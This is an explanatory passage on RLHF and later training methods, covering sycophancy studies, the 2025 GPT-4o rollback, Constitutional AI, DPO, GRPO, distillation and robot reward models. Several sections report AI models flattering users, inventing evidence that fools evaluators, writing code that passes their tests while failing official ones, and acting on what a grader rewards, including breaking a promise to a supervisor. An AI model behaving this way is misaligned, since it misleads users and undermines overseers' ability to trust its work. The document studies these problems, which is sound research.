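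More comparisons from the same raters help only when the reward model predicts their judgements poorly, which is the problem behind the over-optimisation curves. Raters who can't check the model's work need more time, more knowledge or a better view, such as the one provided by the white lines that made the robot hand's false grasp visible. If the raters share a bias, more comparisons train the reward model to reproduce it more accurately.

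### How training enlarges a bias

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model makes it more common. They start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^{r/β}. Take a user with a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. The odds of agreement after training are then

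$$\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{trained}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{correct})}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agree}\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{correct}\bigr]}$$

where the averages run over the starting model's answers of each kind. Suppose the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time, every agreeing answer scores just 0.05 more than every correction, and β is 0.02. The odds rise twelvefold, and the trained model agrees 75 per cent of the time. If corrections score 0.05 more instead, agreement falls to 2 per cent. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the direction is the same.

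Agreement can become more common even if the reward model scores it lower on average than correction. Suppose every correction scores 1.0, 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0.9, and the remaining one scores 1.2. The formula multiplies the odds of agreement by about 220, because the rare high-scoring answer outweighs the other 99.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they told a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the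 theory predicts.

### What raters' choices encourage

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised an argument or poem more if the user claimed to have written it. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even with the words "but I'm really not sure", reduced LLaMA 2's accuracy by up to 27 per cent. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

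To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the rater chose. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 per cent. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

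Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared a correction of each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the test hard, they chose each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned about helpfulness from human judgements, scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake scored higher much more often, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still beat them 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Many probably couldn't tell which answer was right. They were judging somebody else's belief, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed explains their errors only where they shared the misconception.

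The researchers also measured how often the reward model missed truthful answers. They instructed a chatbot to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception, and used the reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected answers were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer would have reduced this to about 25 per cent. So in about half of these cases, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

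### When raters cannot check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people directly. The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, on two tasks with known answers, and had people judge the output before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

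For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. The other was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit to assess arguments about the same kind of passage.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
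|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

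Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but after RLHF the inventions were more convincing. In one case the model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on a few simple tests. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's attempt. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, so they hadn't become careless.

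The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because no human judgements went into that model's training. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward imitated the students fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the students themselves.

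Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The same reinforcement learning worked well with a better reward, so the harm came from rewarding what looked right.

### Amplified by raters or inherited?

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. Many researchers nevertheless considered training on human preferences the main cause. Two studies from late 2026 looked for the origin of sycophancy by testing versions of open models that developers had released from successive stages of training.

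In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families at different stages of training for three kinds of sycophancy, which were giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and flattering people who ask for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points, came when one model was trained on verifiable rewards, which a program calculates without a rater.

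This doesn't rule out human raters as a cause of sycophancy. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used methods such as DPO rather than InstructGPT's reward model and PPO. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models may have copied habits that raters had encouraged in the larger ones. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each model family. It was stronger on average for the preferred answers in the comparisons than for the rejected ones.

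Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have been using the word "sycophancy" for two behaviours. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, somebody claimed that a wrong option was right. Models that had only been pretrained already gave way to such claims, and they were swayed more by a professor than by a stranger who was usually wrong. In other tests, the model answered correctly and the user then objected without giving a reason. Most pretrained models kept their answers, but all the fine-tuned versions gave them up more often, even some that they had held firmly. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced it in one model family and added to it in another.

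They also found a flaw in the usual measure, the share of answers that change in response to a user's claim. Suppose a model's correct answer leads the wrong one by 1 on a logarithmic scale, and a user's claim shifts the balance by 2 toward the wrong one, so the answer flips. If further training raises the lead to 3, the same claim still shifts the balance by 2 but no longer flips the answer. Fine-tuning increases these leads considerably, so a model can seem more independent of its users only because it has become more certain of its answers.

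The two studies' results for pretrained models differ. These models scored between 59 and 78 per cent on Yang and colleagues' test of giving way under pressure, while most of the pretrained models in Yao and colleagues' study did not give way. The form of the pressure may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the most elaborate of which included citations, while Yao and colleagues used only "I don't think that's right."

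Sycophancy can evidently arise without raters, and preference training does not always affect it the same way. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that agreement grows only where the reward favours it. Even when a model is sycophantic before reinforcement learning, a good reward model should correct it. Sharma and colleagues point out that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy present at the start, which it did not do.

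### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called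 this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

The checks before release relied on the same kind of approval. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

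Unlike a paid rater's judgement, a thumbs-up comes from the person whose belief or plan is being discussed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that models become more sycophantic when feedback comes from the person who wrote the prompt rather than from somebody else, because people tend to favour answers that match what they already think.

### What agreeable answers do to people

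*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for personal advice. The models affirmed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. That figure seems to be in percentage points, because in a chart from the study reproduced by the news site The Decoder, people affirm the user in 39 per cent of cases and the models' rates are 38 to 55 points higher. On that chart, even the least agreeable model affirms users about twice as often as people do.

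The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. A preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these effects.

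Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. This is a problem for any company that trains on its users' ratings, because the answers that made people behave worse towards others would have scored higher. The study compares finished models with people, so it can't show which stage of training made the models so agreeable.

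### The same pressure from automated graders

Much recent training uses programs or other models as graders. A July 2026 study looked at how models respond to these graders rather than to human raters, but it is relevant to what happens when a model learns what its judge rewards.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied reward-seeking, where a model does what it believes its grader rewards. In one test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model had to give a random odd number, but its prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

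To measure this tendency, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

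If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be near zero for a model that ignored both the grader and the leadership, and negative for one that followed the leadership.

The gap widened as OpenAI's o3 model went through reinforcement learning without any safety training. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended much more than it had earlier on whether the articles described graders as rewarding honesty or success. To check their method, the researchers also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, that others had trained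 to exploit its graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

### Faults that better practice can fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the method's problems by whether better practice could solve them. The problems they consider tractable include hurried or careless raters, unrepresentative raters, and reward models that generalise badly from good data. They treat others as limits of the method itself: people can't judge work that is too difficult for them, a model can learn to mislead them, a model trained hard enough on any imperfect reward is liable to exploit its flaws, and one reward model can't represent people who want different things.

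The problem in Wen and colleagues' reading task is partly fixable. The evaluators had three minutes for a long passage, while the answers treated as correct came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, so more time would presumably have prevented many of the mistakes. Human rating has a real limit when nobody can check the work in any reasonable time, and developers increasingly want models to do such work.

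### Helping the raters

One proposal is to give raters a model's criticism of the answer they are judging. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that people who read such criticisms noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of passages as Wen and colleagues. Judges who couldn't read the passage were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one.

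These figures measure how well people judge. A model trained on the improved judgements could still mislead its raters, because training would also reward it for errors that the critics or debaters miss. Wen and colleagues note that most work on assisting raters hasn't been tested on subtle, misleading mistakes.

Prompting a reward model to favor truthful answers can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers, without any new human data, but it still did much worse than an ideal judge on the misconceptions. The question put to human raters also matters, as training them in regret for the delivery game showed.

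Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agree}\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{correct}\bigr]}\right)$$

In the example where agreeing answers scored 0.05 more, λ is 0.05, and the model still agrees 20 per cent of the time. The formula removes the increase in sycophancy but leaves whatever the model started with. Shapira and colleagues derived the formula without testing it in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The method also needs a detector that distinguishes agreement from neutrality, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

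Detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity has worked less well. An earlier method scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing scores 50, at identifying bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models, and it did little better than guessing. The most effective remedy in their study was to train on correctness itself, which is possible only where somebody already has the right answer or a program can check the model's answer.

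## What replaced parts of the ChatGPT recipe after 2022

Since 2022, developers have found substitutes for human demonstrations, human raters, the reward model and PPO, usually because the originals were slow, expensive or easy to fool. They combine old and new parts, so few current models follow either the 2022 recipe or any single alternative.

### A language model in place of the rater

Anthropic's earlier assistant had often dodged sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasive answers. Correcting this with human feedback would have meant collecting new comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model compare answers for harmlessness, following a list of written principles they called a constitution. They argued that anyone could read these principles to see what the model was being trained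 to do, which nobody could work out by reading tens of thousands of comparisons.

The first stage starts with a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful, and which therefore helps with harmful requests too:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm.
2. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly.
3. The program asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
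4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model learns to copy the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

One prompt was the question about stealing from a grocery store, which InstructGPT had answered with practical advice. The model first recommended small items such as candy and gum. In its first revision, it advised against theft and suggested food banks. Its critiques were often inaccurate, and in one it objected that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, but the revisions were still usually less harmful. In large models, leaving out the critique made almost no difference, but the researchers kept it because it might show how the model reasoned.

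In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and assigns a probability to each letter. These probabilities, say 0.8 and 0.2, replace the 1 and 0 that a human choice would contribute to the reward model's loss. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then ran reinforcement learning as before.

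Researchers also tried letting the judging model reason step by step before it chose between two answers. It then gave one of them a probability close to 1 almost every time, and chatbots trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better.

Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation and found the helpful-only model the most harmful, followed by the first-stage model, then a model trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The second-stage model was significantly less harmful than all three and almost never evasive. It was also less harmful than the human-feedback models at the same level of helpfulness.

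However, the comparison gave the new method an advantage. The crowdworkers were told to prefer, among equally harmless answers, the one that explained its objection. The human comparisons used to train the rival model were made before that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions rather than from replacing the human raters. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed new human comparisons made under the new instructions.

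AI feedback can also lead to over-optimisation. With too much training, the model became harsh, or told people who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage preachy answers seemed to help and needed no new comparisons.

People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, the principles, the worked examples in the prompts, and nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them. They also warned that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not observed closely.

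### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the ideal policy under InstructGPT's KL-penalised reward:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Calculating it would mean scoring every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

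$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss, with the policy π in place of π_best, gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

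Suppose β is 0.1, and the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Before training, neither value has changed, so the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the log-probabilities are −35 and −43. The preferred answer has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 5, a difference of 10. Multiplying that by β gives 1, which raises the predicted chance to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. The next adjustment is also smaller, in proportion to 0.27 instead of 0.5, because the model already ranks this pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

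DPO uses two models in training, the policy and a frozen copy of it, while PPO uses four. DPO also doesn't generate new answers during training. In tests on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written references about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58 per cent of the time, though two people judging the same pair agreed only 65 per cent of the time. The models trained in these tests had at most 6 billion parameters.

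The main weakness of DPO is that it trains only on the answers in its dataset. In the example, log-probabilities of −45 and −53 would give the same loss of 0.31, even though the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than both. With PPO, the model would eventually generate some of those answers and the reward model would score them, but DPO has no such step.

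This matters most when the comparisons come from a different model or an early version of the current one. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) cites several studies in which PPO consistently outperformed DPO, and attributes the advantage to fresh samples. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes work by Xu and colleagues in which DPO did not improve results on difficult tasks such as writing code.

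A version called online DPO corrects much of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method. The current model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair for the DPO loss. Online DPO therefore needs a reward model again, but not PPO's value function. It also suggests that fresh samples matter more than the choice between the DPO and PPO losses. The 2017 Pong experiment had similarly shown the need for fresh comparisons.

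Training on a fixed set of pairs remains attractive when each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to a model that carries out long research tasks. It pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts at a task with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, which gives four pairs per task and produced about 21,000 in total.

### Checks in place of the learned score

A reward model only predicts what people would approve of, but for some tasks a program can check the result directly. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known solution. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that repairs software and receives a reward of 1 if the repair passes the relevant tests and 0 if it doesn't. These verifiable rewards remove the reward model's errors, but a model can still earn them with a wrong argument that ends in the right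 number or a faulty program that passes a short list of tests.

Verifiable rewards are often combined with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In place of PPO's value function, GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each result with the group's average. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

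$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Take the question "A shirt costs £40 after a 20 per cent discount. What was the original price?" The correct answer is £50. Suppose the model tries four times:

| Model's working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ÷ 0.8 | £50 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 40 × 1.2 | £48 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 40 + 20 | £60 | 0 | −0.58 |
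| 40 × 0.8 | £32 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of the first answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens more or less likely accordingly, usually with the same clipping as PPO. If three answers had been right, each would have got only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success or failure has the greatest effect.

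If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason, Li and colleagues used only 293 moderately difficult tasks when they trained a model with GRPO for comparison, although they had 2,338 available. GRPO saves the memory that a value function would need, but it requires several attempts at every prompt. It also gives no credit for a good step in a wrong answer. It therefore suits short problems with a clear result better than long tasks that the model rarely completes.

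### Written scoring guides for tone, advice and refusals

A program can't check the answer to the patient's ibuprofen question in the same way. It could look for the word "pharmacist", but the model would soon learn to include it in every answer. Whether the advice is clear, the tone considerate or a refusal justified depends on the meaning of the whole answer and on who is asking.

For such tasks, developers can write a scoring guide, or rubric, and have a language model apply it. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for telling the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first and 3 for explaining the effect on blood pressure, and deduct 4 for calling the combination perfectly safe. An answer with both the advice and the explanation would score 8, one with only the advice 5, and "Yes, that is perfectly safe" −4. GRPO can compare these scores just as it compares the scores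 for right and wrong sums.

OpenAI had already used a rubric for GPT-4's refusals. Its later method, rule-based rewards, breaks the desired behaviour into small statements that a language model can mark as true or false, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer judges the user". The method adds the results to an ordinary reward model's score. Bai and colleagues expected that constitutional methods could likewise change a model's tone or make it add more warnings to certain kinds of advice.

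Splitting a judgement into small questions makes the grader's task easier and lets people see what the training rewards. People still have to decide what belongs in the written grading guide and how much each item counts. If the guide leaves out brevity, training won't reward the model for being brief. The grader can also make mistakes that the model learns to exploit, so the guide reduces misleading answers but doesn't eliminate them.

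### A teacher's corrections in place of demonstrations

Developers can also train a "student" model to copy answers from a stronger "teacher" model instead of human demonstrations, a technique called distillation. Like a driving network that only copies a good driver, the student never learns to recover from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a very strong teacher may be a poor choice for a small student, which may be unable to learn from its long, complicated answers.

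On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher judge every token of it. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the advantage of each token is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher's probability is 0.9 and the student's 0.45, it is +0.69. A 300-token answer thus yields 300 corrections, where a verifiable reward yields a single number.

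In one example, the problem was to work out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began this wrong line of thought. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration, and the two methods match closely:

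| | DAgger | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets into the situations | The learner, sometimes with help from the expert | The student |
| Who corrects | A person or a planning program | A stronger language model |
| Form of the correction | The action the expert would take | The teacher's probability for the token the student chose |
| Earlier data | Kept for every later round | Usually discarded after an update |

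Human experts found it awkward to label somebody else's moves, but a language model can do it easily and can score a whole answer in a single pass.

On-policy distillation can also take much less computing than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the team behind Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. After ordinary distillation, a model solved 55.0 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of graphics processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. These hours don't include training the teacher. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that public reports on the models MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 also describe a shift towards this kind of training.

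On long tasks, a weak student may fail so early that the teacher has nothing useful to correct. Li and colleagues therefore went back to DAgger itself. At each turn of a software repair, either the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher's share of turns falls as training goes on. At every turn, the teacher also writes down what it would do, and the student learns to copy this. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software faults, their student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 26.2 per cent after on-policy distillation. On another test, with only 100 tasks, the lead was 3.0 percentage points. Their method needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can also be a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available.

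Distillation passes on the teacher's faults as well as its skills. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher may approve of a bad answer or push the student away from a correct answer that the teacher would not have written. Its method uses the teacher's corrections only when they agree with a separate check of the result.

A student can therefore pick up preferences that raters taught its teacher, even if no rater sees the student's outputs. But the strongest model in a family has no stronger teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) partly addresses this by using a model that is given the reference solution to teach a copy that is not, though someone must still supply that solution.

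### What people still compare

Company documents show that developers still use human comparisons, but give little detail. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means choosing between answers. Anthropic uses the same words in its card for Claude Opus 5, so this seems to be standing practice. The company also says that the later stages of training aim at the values in Claude's constitution, which has grown from the 2022 research list into a public document.

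Anthropic doesn't disclose how many comparisons it collects, what they are about or how it uses them. It might use them to train a reward model, to supply pairs for a method like DPO, or mainly to test whether AI judgements match human ones. Raters would have much more influence over the finished model with some of these uses than with others.

OpenAI discloses even less about comparisons. In its GPT-5.6 card, it listed information from "human trainers and researchers" among the training data. The training section of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, omits this. In that section, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and follow written policies. Elsewhere, it attributes better behaviour partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't specify whether people, models or programs do the grading.

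European Union rules require a separate account of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that people still produce some of it. Outside suppliers create data for many tasks, and experienced professionals helped make examples of office work. Earlier OpenAI models generated other examples, and specialised models may have generated some for instruction following and safety. The summary doesn't mention human comparisons, but the EU form has no question about them, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them. OpenAI also acknowledges that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, unless they opt out. It doesn't specify whether that includes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it partly blamed for the sycophantic update of 2025.

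## Robots trained with people in the loop, 2018 to 2026

While human feedback spread to chatbots, some robot researchers tried to get more information from each comparison, and others had a person take the controls whenever a robot went wrong. Since about 2024, both groups have borrowed methods from language model research, mainly by starting with a large pretrained policy. Some researchers now treat a takeover as a kind of comparison.

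### Making comparisons go further

*PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, instead of the 900 needed in 2017. It made two main changes. Before anyone compares any clips, the robot practises reaching unfamiliar positions, so the first clips show more than random twitching. Whenever the reward model changes, the computer recalculates the rewards for all earlier practice, so the robot can keep learning from it.

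In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh first trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, so that it could adapt to a new task with only a few more. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, this reduced the feedback needed for a new task by a factor of 20. This figure excludes the comparisons for the earlier tasks, which take little effort to collect in a simulator with known rewards but much more elsewhere.

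Robotics then gained a counterpart to the pretrained language model, the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, and train it further on recorded robot movements. The resulting policy is fairly competent from the start, so its attempts are worth comparing and direct preference optimisation (DPO) becomes usable. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zijian Zhang and colleagues that applied DPO to pick-and-place tasks, using human preferences between a model's own attempts.

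### A reward model for many robots

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model for many tasks and robots. Earlier general reward models learned from successful demonstrations, in which a program can label progress automatically, from 0 in the first frame to 1 in the last. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot can make progress and then lose it, for example by carrying a marker to the pen holder and then dropping it. Labelling every frame by hand would cost too much. Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one avoids the problem, because the model only has to learn that the successful attempt was better.

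No rater made these comparisons. A program built them from more than a million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot, in three ways:

- It paired a success with a failure, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one, under the same instruction.
- It paired recordings of two different tasks and gave the instruction for one of them, so that doing the wrong task well counted as worse.
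- It played part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work, and paired this with the original.

The model receives eight frames from each recording in a pair, however long the recording is, so it can't use length as a sign of quality the way chatbot reward models often do.

Liang and colleagues measured what the comparisons added by testing how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new surroundings. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained only on progress reached 0.31. Comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

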